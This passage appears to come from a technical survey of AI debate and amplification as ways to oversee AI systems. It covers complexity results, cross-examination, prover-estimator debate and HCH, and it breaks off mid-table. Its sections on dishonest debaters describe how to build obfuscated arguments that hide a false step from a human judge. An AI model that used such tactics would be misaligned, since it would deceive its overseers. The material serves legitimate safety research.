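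Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, trace the idea from there to Feige and Kilian, who in 1997 studied games between two competing provers with unlimited computing power and an efficient judge. In these "refereed games" the judge can question each prover in private. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian proved that with polynomially many turns, the judge can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and probably much more. Privacy helps the judge because each prover has to answer without knowing what the other has heard.

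The halving game can fail when the simulation involves chance. If every step includes some randomness, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is nearly impossible, which leaves Bob no single step to attack. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play that version, and they left the problem open.

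### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

The PSPACE result applies to perfect play on formal problems. For ordinary questions, Irving and colleagues rely on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out the beaches, the weather and the prices. The whole tree of arguments is too large to show anyone, but a single path through it is good evidence if strong opponents chose it.

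Honesty has an advantage because a liar must defend every point the opponent might attack, while the opponent needs to find only one point where the defense fails. Debaters must therefore stick to their claims. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through the debate and proposes Hawaii, she loses.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing one pixel of the real image. The judge identified 59.4% of the images correctly from six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel debates, so about half of the gain over random pixels came from making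 the liar commit to a digit.

This is only a toy experiment, and an easy one for the honest player because nobody could lie about a pixel. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For instance, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers think this is because players could reveal only the digit's own pixels, not the empty background. Under those rules, an honest player could not show that a stroke of the supposed 8 was missing. Refuting a lie is easier than telling one only if the rules let the honest player show the evidence against it.

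Irving and colleagues also worry about judgments that combine many lines of evidence, since a debate follows only one. One side can summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the game with 16 studies, but they are not sure it works in general.

### Cross-examination

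In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who were not experts. Dishonest debaters benefited from vague terms, which they could later interpret however suited them. For example, suppose Alice says that nine studies are good, five published "between 2000 and 2010" and four "between 2010 and 2020", but she has counted one study from 2010 twice. Whichever period Bob disputes, Alice says that it includes 2010. Each count is then correct, but the total should be eight.

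The team added cross-examination to fix this. The developers save a copy of Alice when she makes a claim, and Bob can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument he plans to attack. Bob asks it which period includes 2010. If the copy names only the earlier period, Bob disputes the number for the later one. If it names both, he disputes the addition. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

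In the formal version, this raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a Sudoku-like grid with 2<sup>n</sup> rows has a solution when a short program generates the clues. Ordinary debate fails here because Alice can't write out the completed grid. Any short description of it will be vague, so she can change what it means from round to round.

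With cross-examination, Bob can ask fresh copies of Alice about individual cells. No copy knows what the others were asked, so each answer depends only on the cell, and together the answers form one fixed grid that nobody has to write out. If Alice's claim is false, that grid must break a rule somewhere. Bob points to the place, and the judge checks a few cells. If the claim is true, an honest Alice answers from a valid solution, and Bob can't find a broken rule. In the early 1990s, complexity theorists had found that a judge who questions two cooperating provers separately has the same power.

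The argument assumes that Bob knows what Alice's copies would say, which is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model. Cross-examination also gives a debater an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing exactly with its own copies. The OpenAI team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

### How little the judge has to read

A transcript of a million bits is short compared with a computation of 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, but it is long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of the transcript the judge must read. Suppose everyone involved knows a function f that takes n bits and returns one. Its debate query complexity, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript combined that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest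 side plays well. The debaters may write as much as they like.

Their main protocol is also a form of cross-examination, except that Alice commits herself by writing everything down. Take a circuit for f, a network of s gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice, who claims that the output is 0, writes out the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and then the value Alice gave for that gate and for its two inputs. If the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if Bob has named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice does. Therefore

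DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

The protocol is correct because a list that starts from the true input bits, and in which every gate's value follows from its inputs, must end in the true output. So if f is 1, Alice either wrote 1 at the output or made a mistake at some gate.

For a circuit with s = 10<sup>12</sup> gates, log s is just under 40, so the judge reads 43 bits, 40 of which specify where to look. Alternatively, the debaters could walk down the circuit from the output, choosing one input at each gate, while the judge reads the whole path. She would then read one bit more than the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on its longest path. That is a small number of bits for a shallow circuit, but for a circuit with a trillion gates and a depth of a million, she would read about a million bits.

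Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge herself. In an ordinary debate, the judge's rule for picking the winner is a computation of polynomial length, so a circuit can carry it out. After the debate, Alice writes out that circuit's work on the transcript and Bob names an error. If ten million gates are enough to judge the million-bit transcript, the real judge inspects 27 bits. This gives their main theorem:

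PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

The suffix "/poly" means that the computer may also use a fixed text of polynomial length, the same for all questions of a given length. The theorem also holds in the other direction. If a judge reads a·log n bits, there are fewer than n<sup>a</sup> places she might ever look, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything she does, and the debaters can skip every round that she would never read. Debate with a logarithmic number of inspected bits can settle every question that ordinary debate can.

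The same counting argument gives a lower bound. Across all possible debates, a judge who inspects at most ℓ bits per debate can look at no more than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1 different positions. If f depends on all n input bits, those positions must include every input bit, so DQC(f) ≥ log n. A judge who may flip coins and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits.

In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and their own formula gives 63 if judging the ordinary debate takes n³ gates. They can't easily show that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum, because a proof that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 queries would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

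An older result, which the 2026 paper does not cite, looks even stronger. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, and one of them adds a proof, checkable at random spots, that a judge who read the whole debate would have agreed. However, that number leaves out the question, which the judge reads in full and may compute on for polynomial time, while the 2026 paper counts every bit of the question that the judge reads. The judge's verdict is also only probably right when the claim is false.

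None of these numbers measures a person's working time. To apply the 43-bit bound to the research agent, someone would need a circuit that computes whether a study is sound, and that circuit would replace the expert. If the expert stays, the debate ends with her reading a study, which takes hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort needed to answer questions about human values among their open problems.

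### The guarantee and its conditions

The correct answer to a question is defined here as M(H). The procedure M has the judge H decide every possible debate on the question, then works back to the opening, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Running M would require consulting H exponentially many times, but a single debate between perfect players gives the same verdict with one consultation. This guarantee holds for every question in the class, not just on average over a distribution μ. Completeness and soundness are perfect (c = 1 and s = 0), so correct answers are always accepted and incorrect ones never are.

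The theorem uses no preference data, so it has no coverage term and doesn't depend on a number of comparisons. In practice, Irving and colleagues expect that judging every debate would take too much human time, and they suggest training a model on people's verdicts to act as the judge. Training would then rely on recorded human judgments again, but of short debates instead of whole research reports.

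The judge must also never err on a small step, and a small step may not be simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debate ends with one inference full of words she doesn't know, and she has to decide whether it follows from statements both sides accept. The researchers think a person with basic mathematics could do this, but they expect the example to leave readers uneasy.

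The question must also come with a fixed rule for what counts as a legal split and evidence that the debaters can show. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, in principle, the system could be limited only by the models' capacity and the developers' ability to train them, not by the judge's limits. They call their complexity results "analogies only".

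Perfect play is the hardest condition to meet, especially for Bob. When the circuit has a trillion gates, Alice writes 125 gigabytes and Bob has to find a wrong bit in them. With unlimited computing power he can recompute everything, but a real debater may know that Alice's conclusion is false and still not know which step to challenge. He then loses to this kind of obfuscated argument even though his side is right.

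## Debate between debaters with limited computing power

The OpenAI team ran into the problem of flaws that neither side can locate in its debates about physics puzzles. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

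Free-text debates did not achieve this, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention elsewhere. The team therefore split debates into rounds. Each side backed its position with two to four short claims and objected to the other side's claims, and the next round covered only one disputed objection. The judge ruled only on the last and narrowest dispute. These rules made evasion harder but worked only if the honest debater could tell which claim to object to.

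### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) named the remaining problem the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find a false step.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range that does, and picking correctly every time would amount to factoring the number. If both primes have 1,024 bits, about 1,024 rounds of halving leave a single candidate. When Bob has to guess, the chance that this candidate is a factor is below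 one in 2<sup>1000</sup>. The judge divides the number by the candidate, finds a remainder, and rules for Alice.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in a real debate. Bob's argument is a proof that the fast test works, and he might persuade the judge that people would have found any mistake in such a proof, whereas nobody expects to find a factor by chance. They worry more about arguments that look normal, and they describe how to construct them.

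Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can defend each claim the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and if Bob knows nothing more, he has one chance in 1,024 of picking the false one.

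The researchers built similar trees of claims about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every physics problem they had studied allowed such a tree. The honest arguments looked much like these trees. One honest tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on one of its smallest claims. In both cases the judge hears one debater say that every step is very probably right, and the other say that with so many steps, one must be wrong.

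The evidence for this is thin. Barnes and Christiano report no win rates for obfuscated arguments and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But their method for constructing such arguments is logically sound and takes no unusual skill.

An honest Bob can still win if checking steps at random would turn up a flaw. That happens if the argument is short, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Otherwise debate loses its extra power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. MA contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a checker can verify using coin flips, and most complexity theorists think it is far smaller than PSPACE.

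### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up splitting and make the debaters prepare everything in advance. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a procedure M that settles a question in T steps with S bits of memory while consulting the human judge H. Their theorem gives a debate in which the honest side takes on the order of T log T steps, the program that enforces the rules takes on the order of S log T steps, and H answers a constant number of queries, however large T is. If H always gives the same answer to the same query, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

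The honest debater can do this because it first runs all of M, predicting what H would say at each step. This gives it a complete, correct record to check the opponent's statements against. In the halving game, Bob can look up which half contains the error instead of searching for it.

A further theorem covers a judge whose answers to the same question can vary, and the researchers checked its proof in Lean. They also explain why the method needs an opponent. For problems with a precise mathematical definition, a single prover can convince an efficient judge of any true statement in PSPACE, but this result fails when the problem contains a black box, such as human judgment.

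During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of H, and only the query at the end goes to a real person. In the intended example, a rater would read a few sentences of a contract, no matter how long it is. After training, the debate still runs but without people, and the developers trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

This approach requires debaters to be able to write out the complete argument in a form that a patient person could check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their later work that, for a programmer, this means documentation so thorough that it already answers every plausible criticism of the code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how such a text may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. For example, if translating the reasoning for people squares its length, a million steps become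 a trillion.

The research agent faces the same difficulty. If its claim rests on 99 studies, the soundness of each study rests on 99 further claims, and so on for five levels, then the bottom level of the full tree has 99<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.5 billion, claims. The judge would rule on only one of them, but the debaters would have to work through them all.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

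Prover-estimator debate brings back splitting. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely the parts are to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. In the corrected version, d is the number of levels, q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and ρ is a limit on how sensitive Alice's argument may be. A debate goes as follows.

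1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims, and the agreed rule determines how their truth settles the claim.
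3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The program draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule. The gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability, times the stake for the round, goes to Alice if she named the right direction and to Bob if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, along with the probability that Bob gave it, and the next round begins at step 2 with a stake ρ times as high.
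6. After d splits, H rules on the last claim. Alice must supply the evidence for it without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt the evidence to what happened earlier. The gap between H's ruling and Bob's probability counts in full.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the reward in step 1 is 1/4,096. The stakes then rise to 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and finally to 1 for the final ruling. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

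Alice gains little from obfuscation here. Suppose one of her q sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice picks one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she does this again, his next estimate is off by 1/q². Bob never has to find the flaw. To earn a reward, Alice has to find a claim where Bob's probability is wrong and know in which direction, which she can't do if she doesn't know where her own argument fails.

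### How much doubt an argument can take

This helps an honest Bob, but a dishonest Bob can also use it to attack a true argument by spreading a little doubt over many sub-claims. The stability requirement limits how much damage he can do. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, any probability distribution over answers to the sub-claims that gets each one wrong with probability at most ε makes the combined verdict wrong with probability at most ρε.

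If 66 of 99 studies support the agent's claim, 17 of them must fail to flip the majority. The most damaging distribution always makes a random 17 of the 66 fail. Each study then fails with probability 17/66 and the verdict is always wrong, so ρ is just under 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get exactly 4 for a large literature in which two thirds of the studies say that a drug works. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one failure is enough. Bob can give each of the 50 just a 2% chance of failing and still make the verdict wrong every time, so ρ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 studies to be good, ρ is 99.

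Completeness has a second condition, which the researchers call provability. One strategy that Alice is able to play must answer every sub-claim in the tree correctly, as well as the main question. An AI system that reached a correct conclusion by pattern recognition, and doesn't know whether the human-readable steps are true, fails this condition. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction γ of the questions from μ, then on all but 2γ of the questions an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least

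1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>,

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 this floor is 1/4,096.

To see why the floor holds, suppose the true answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of 20%. His lie saves him 0.8/4,096 in step 1. If he gives honest probabilities for the 99 studies in the first split, Alice, who has said that 20% was too low, earns 0.8/1,024. If he instead lowers those probabilities to fit the 20%, stability forces an error of at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 on some study. Alice picks that study, and the stake is now four times as high. Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of four in each round while the stakes grow by the same factor, so he loses at least 0.8/1,024, four times what he saved.

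With 50 supporting studies and ρ still set to 4, the argument fails. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, and then that exactly one of Alice's 50 studies is bad, with each equally likely. His two statements agree, so Alice scores nothing in that round. When she picks a study, Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.02. If he tells the truth from then on, she gets a total of 0.02/256, less than a third of the floor. Bob would say the same things, and be right, if one of the 50 studies really were bad and nobody knew which. The protocol treats the two cases the same way, so it rejects the argument in both.

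### What Bob has to compute

The soundness theorem is an average over the question distribution μ, and a later section takes up what that means for safety. For every strategy Alice might play and every margin η above zero, there is a Bob against whom her expected reward is at most

P[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η.

An Alice who gets 90% of the questions right can therefore expect no more than 90% of the floor, plus η.

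The proof constructs Bob step by step. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the construction moves them a little in the direction the test indicates. This is an ordinary optimization method, and a standard bound on its speed shows that no such test remains after a limited number of corrections. Alice's own choices in the debate are among these tests, so she can no longer predict the direction of Bob's errors. Nobody could run this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. It only proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him.

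Bob's size is on the order of q·2<sup>3q</sup>·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each of his steps may call Alice's strategy. The exponential factor arises because Bob keeps track of 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers. For 99 studies in one split, 2<sup>3q</sup> is about 10<sup>89</sup>. The theorem is useful only if q is a small constant, so Alice would have to present her studies in small groups.

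The bound on Bob's work also rises as η shrinks, and η has to be well below the reward floor or it would hide the difference between an honest Alice and a lying one. As a result, 1/η² grows like ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>. As levels are added, the bound therefore grows more slowly than the full tree, q<sup>d</sup>, only if ρ² is smaller than q. If six studies out of a group of nine support a claim, ρ is 3 and ρ² equals q, so the bound does not grow more slowly than the tree. A real Bob may need to do much less work, because the bound is only an upper limit. The researchers list whether there is a matching lower limit as an open question.

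A corollary bounds how often Alice answers wrongly in equilibrium. Let F be the floor 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> and w the fraction of questions that she answers wrongly. Suppose that η = εF, that neither player can gain more than εF by switching strategies, and that provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction εF of the questions. By soundness, Alice's reward is at most (1 − w)F + 2εF. By completeness, she could have earned at least F − 2εF by being honest. She can gain at most εF by switching, so w is below 5ε. In every such equilibrium with Alice as the leader, more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of her answers are therefore correct by the standard of M(H).

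For ε = 0.01 this gives more than 95% correct answers, but the conditions are strict. With F = 1/4,096, provability and stability may each fail on no more than one question in 409,600, and the equilibrium has to be accurate to within the same amount. A later section covers the assumption that ordinary training gets that close to an equilibrium. Developers can detect a failure, because Alice's average reward falls below a threshold they know in advance if she cannot find arguments that meet the conditions.

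### The error in the first version

The main theorem of the 2025 version was wrong. In a footnote to the corrected paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the mistake to the definition of stability, which limited changes in conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. A sub-claim's conditional probability takes into account how other sub-claims turned out, while its marginal probability does not.

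Marginal and conditional probabilities differ when errors are correlated. Suppose each of the 66 supporting studies fails with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, 17 or more occur in about one case in 5,000, and the agent's claim looks very safe. But Bob might say that with probability 39% a random 17 of the studies fail, and otherwise none do. Each study still has a 10% marginal probability of failing, but the verdict is wrong 39% of the time. Once one study has failed, each of the others fails with conditional probability 25%. A 10% limit on conditional probabilities excludes this distribution, so the old definition did not protect Alice against it. Bob could still use it, because the debate passes only the chosen study's marginal probability to the next round. An argument could therefore count as stable while an honest Alice lost money defending it.

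Chen, Li and Xun found the error, repaired the proof, and became coauthors on the corrected paper. The repair narrowed the class of acceptable arguments. It also led to a new protocol, because the corrected definition matched a quantity that complexity theorists already knew.

### Letting chance pick the sub-claim

Li and colleagues built their October 2026 protocol on that quantity, which is called fractional block sensitivity. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and states whether each one is true. If her answers don't imply what she said before, she loses at once. Bob then calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she also loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim alone. After d rounds, H rules on the last sub-claim, and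 Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

In the calculation, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of any set of errors that would reverse the verdict at 1 or more. This minimum sum is the fractional block sensitivity. When Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the claim, any 17 errors among the 66 would reverse the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. The sum is 66/17, just under 4, as before.

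Suppose that Alice's conclusion is false. Correcting the sub-claims she misreported would reverse the verdict, so their total weight is at least 1, while all the sub-claims together weigh at most ρ. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a misreported one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in every round, so a single debate catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

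Bob can do all this without knowing whether any study is good. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw among hard sub-claims. His strategy is also the same whatever Alice does, which is why the guarantee holds for each question separately and why honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides. Alice still has to know the answer to every sub-claim she might have to defend, as in prover-estimator debate.

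The table compares three cases at five levels, if every claim in the tree has the same structure as the main claim.

| The claim needs | ρ | Reward floor in prover-estimator debate (1/ρ<sup>6</sup>) | Chance of catching a lie in the October protocol (1/ρ<sup>5</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a majority, and two thirds of the studies support it | 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 1,024 |
| a majority, and 50 of 99 studies support it | 50 | 1 in 15.6 billion | 1 in 312.5 million |
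| all 99 studies to be good | 99 | 1 in 941 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion |

With a 1 in 1,024 chance of being caught, a liar could survive almost every debate. Catching the lie with 99% probability takes about 4,700 debates on the same claim, which is only about one for every two million of the 9.5 billion claims in the full tree. Each debate ends with a ruling by H, though, so the debaters do less work but the judge does more. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one ruling, but the debaters must work through 9.5 billion claims. The new protocol is most attractive when the tree is shallow. If the expert can settle directly whether a study is good, there is only one level, and 17 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability, so she would read at most 17 studies instead of 99.

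### Why no protocol needs far fewer rulings

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose the judge sees the entire tree of claims, has help from an honest Bob, and can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. To be right with probability 1 − ε whatever the truth is, she still needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> rulings from H. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, that is 1,004 rulings, about a fifth of what the protocol uses.

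The proof resembles the two-world argument that ruled out certificates for unrated answers. In one world, 66 of the 99 studies are good. In the other, 17 of those 66 are bad, so the claim is false. If the 17 are chosen at random, a judge who reads one study finds one of them with probability at most 17/66, so about three times out of four she cannot tell which world she is in. However she decides which study to read, there is some choice of the 17 for which she does at least this badly. With more levels, the proof repeats the choice inside each affected sub-claim, until the judge's chance of noticing the change with one query is at most 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

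The bound assumes that the smallest claims all differ and that H is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. Some results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the inner structure of a computation. To apply them here, someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment, which Li and colleagues find implausible.

Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), use a single prover instead of two debaters. For this to work, either the conclusion must survive errors in a small fraction of H's answers, or H must have a particular algebraic form. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition implies low fractional block sensitivity, so it does not get past the bound. The algebraic condition does, but nobody has shown that people's judgments have such a form.

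### True claims that only unstable arguments support

All three of these remedies leave some true claims without a workable debate. How common such claims are depends heavily on the subject, and none of the papers measures it.

The loss seems small for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Li and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that combines fuzzy judgments and would collapse if one of them were wrong, and a calculation supports them. If the expert misjudges 2% of studies at random, her majority verdict is wrong about a third of the time with 50 good studies and 49 bad ones, but practically never with 66 good studies. M(H) is already a poor standard in the first case.

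The agent can also change what it claims. "Between 40% and 60% of the studies support the assumption" is true if 50 of 99 do. Only 11 failures among the good studies, or 10 mistaken rejections among the bad ones, would make it false, so ρ is about 9 instead of 50. For a yes-or-no answer, though, ρ depends heavily on the margin. When a share s of a large literature supports the claim, ρ is s/(s − ½), which is 6 for 60% support and 11 for 55%. At five levels, the chance of catching a lie falls from 1 in 1,024 for two-thirds support to 1 in 7,776 for 60% and 1 in 161,051 for 55%.

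Exact reasoning is different because a mathematical proof or a long computation fails if one step fails. The halving game works for any computation, but both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each level. A million steps take 20 levels, and 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, so this debate saves no computation over checking every step. Ren and Xie's lower bound showed that the coverage approach has trouble with the same kind of task.

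Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This could work for part of mathematics, though fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. It would not help with contracts, which the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses as its main example because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Software falls between the two. Alice can use many overlapping tests, none of them decisive, to support a claim that her code works, and such an argument can be stable. A claim that the code has no security holes is different, because a single hole makes it false.

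Barnes and Christiano's physics problems are the most direct evidence on whether stable arguments are usually available, and they count against it. The problems were short textbook puzzles with clear answers that the debaters understood well, yet the honest arguments still depended on many steps at once. Barnes and Christiano think this happens because experts' concepts rest on experience, so an expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to justify that confidence step by step to a layperson. They believe many important decisions are like this. Their sample was small, and a debater needs only one stable argument for a true claim, even if most of the natural ones are unstable. But nobody has yet shown that trained systems can find such arguments for hard questions.

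Rejecting true claims is safe as long as the developers accept the rejections. If a protocol keeps rejecting plans that look good, the developers will be tempted to raise ρ so that more arguments qualify. With five levels, raising ρ from 4 to 8 lowers the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32,768.

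## Amplification: matching a person with unlimited help

A debate follows one branch of the tree of claims and relies on an opponent to find the bad branch. Amplification uses assistants instead of an opponent. A person splits a hard question and gives the parts to the assistants, and a model learns to give the answer they all reach together. The assistants are copies of that model, so the person gets better help whenever it improves. The standard is the answer she would reach if this process continued without limit.

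Suppose the expert must decide whether most of 99 studies are good. She can split them in two, as Alice did in the debate over 16 studies, and ask one assistant to count the good studies among the first 50 and another to count those among the remaining 49. She then adds the two counts. Each assistant with more than one study delegates in the same way, so nobody reads more than one study or adds more than two numbers.

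In the debate protocols, everyone had to agree beforehand on a rule for combining the sub-claims. In amplification, the expert decides how to combine them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Assistants could estimate each design's costs, its capacity and the groups it would serve badly, but someone still has to weigh cost against fairness. The researchers want the model to learn such value judgments from how the expert combines the answers.

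### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano described the limit of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in January 2016. He imagines a person with a machine that answers every question exactly as she would answer it if she had the machine. The name HCH is a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Write H(q; X) for the person's answer to question q when she can put further questions to X. Then

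HCH(q) = H(q; HCH).

We can also define HCH in levels. HCH<sub>0</sub>(q) is H's answer without help, and HCH<sub>k+1</sub>(q) = H(q; HCH<sub>k</sub>). H is still a person doing a small task, but the task now includes choosing sub-questions and combining the replies. Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

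One of these problems is that the equation can have many solutions. If she always passes the question on unchanged, it becomes HCH(q) = HCH(q), which any answer satisfies. A commenter on the post suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to return the same answer. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out. If she only delegates questions that are simpler than her own, the recursion must end and the solution is unique. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, instead gives the person at the top a fixed budget of calls, and she decides how many each assistant may use.

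In weak HCH, the copies exchange only text, and each copy must be able to read all the text it receives. This rules out even simple tasks that involve a lot of data, such as sorting a million items, because no copy could read the whole list. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, which are references to a text or another copy. The person can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, or send a follow-up question to the copy it refers to. The expert could then receive the whole literature as one pointer and pass halves of it to her assistants without reading any of it.

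If each person works for a day and asks ten questions, a tree with only ten levels contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. When a commenter asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that, with pointers, it could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

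Nobody can run this, so Christiano also defined versions that a developer could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH<sup>P</sup> is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>. In max-HCH, a reinforcement learner maximizes the evaluation a person gives after consulting max-HCH. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its learner, but HCH<sup>P</sup> probably could not match its predictor.

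### Split, delegate, combine, distill

Iterated amplification is a way to train toward this limit. The critical post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* has a compact formula for it:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Amplify(H, A[n]) is the person, H, working with copies of the current model, A[n]. This combined system is slow, so distillation trains a faster model to give the same answers directly. Christiano and colleagues, who call the model X, run four processes at the same time.

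1. They draw a question from a distribution D. The person asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, one after another, and then answers. The program records each of her decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate these decisions.
3. H′ takes her place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to produce the answers from step 3 in one go, without sub-questions.

At first X answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and X can only learn what she can answer alone. Once X can answer those questions, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones. In the running example, X first learns to judge single studies, then to count the good ones among two, then four. After ten doublings it can count them among 1,024. The full tree for that question has 1,024 readings and 1,023 additions, but each training example needs only one split and two calls to X.

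The trained model does not have to follow the splits. Christiano and colleagues regard them as a temporary training aid, because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing puzzles. They used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person to split each question into smaller ones, and counted how many times they had to call it during training.

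| Task | Question | Calls to the splitting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same reshuffling of 64 items? | 7,000 |
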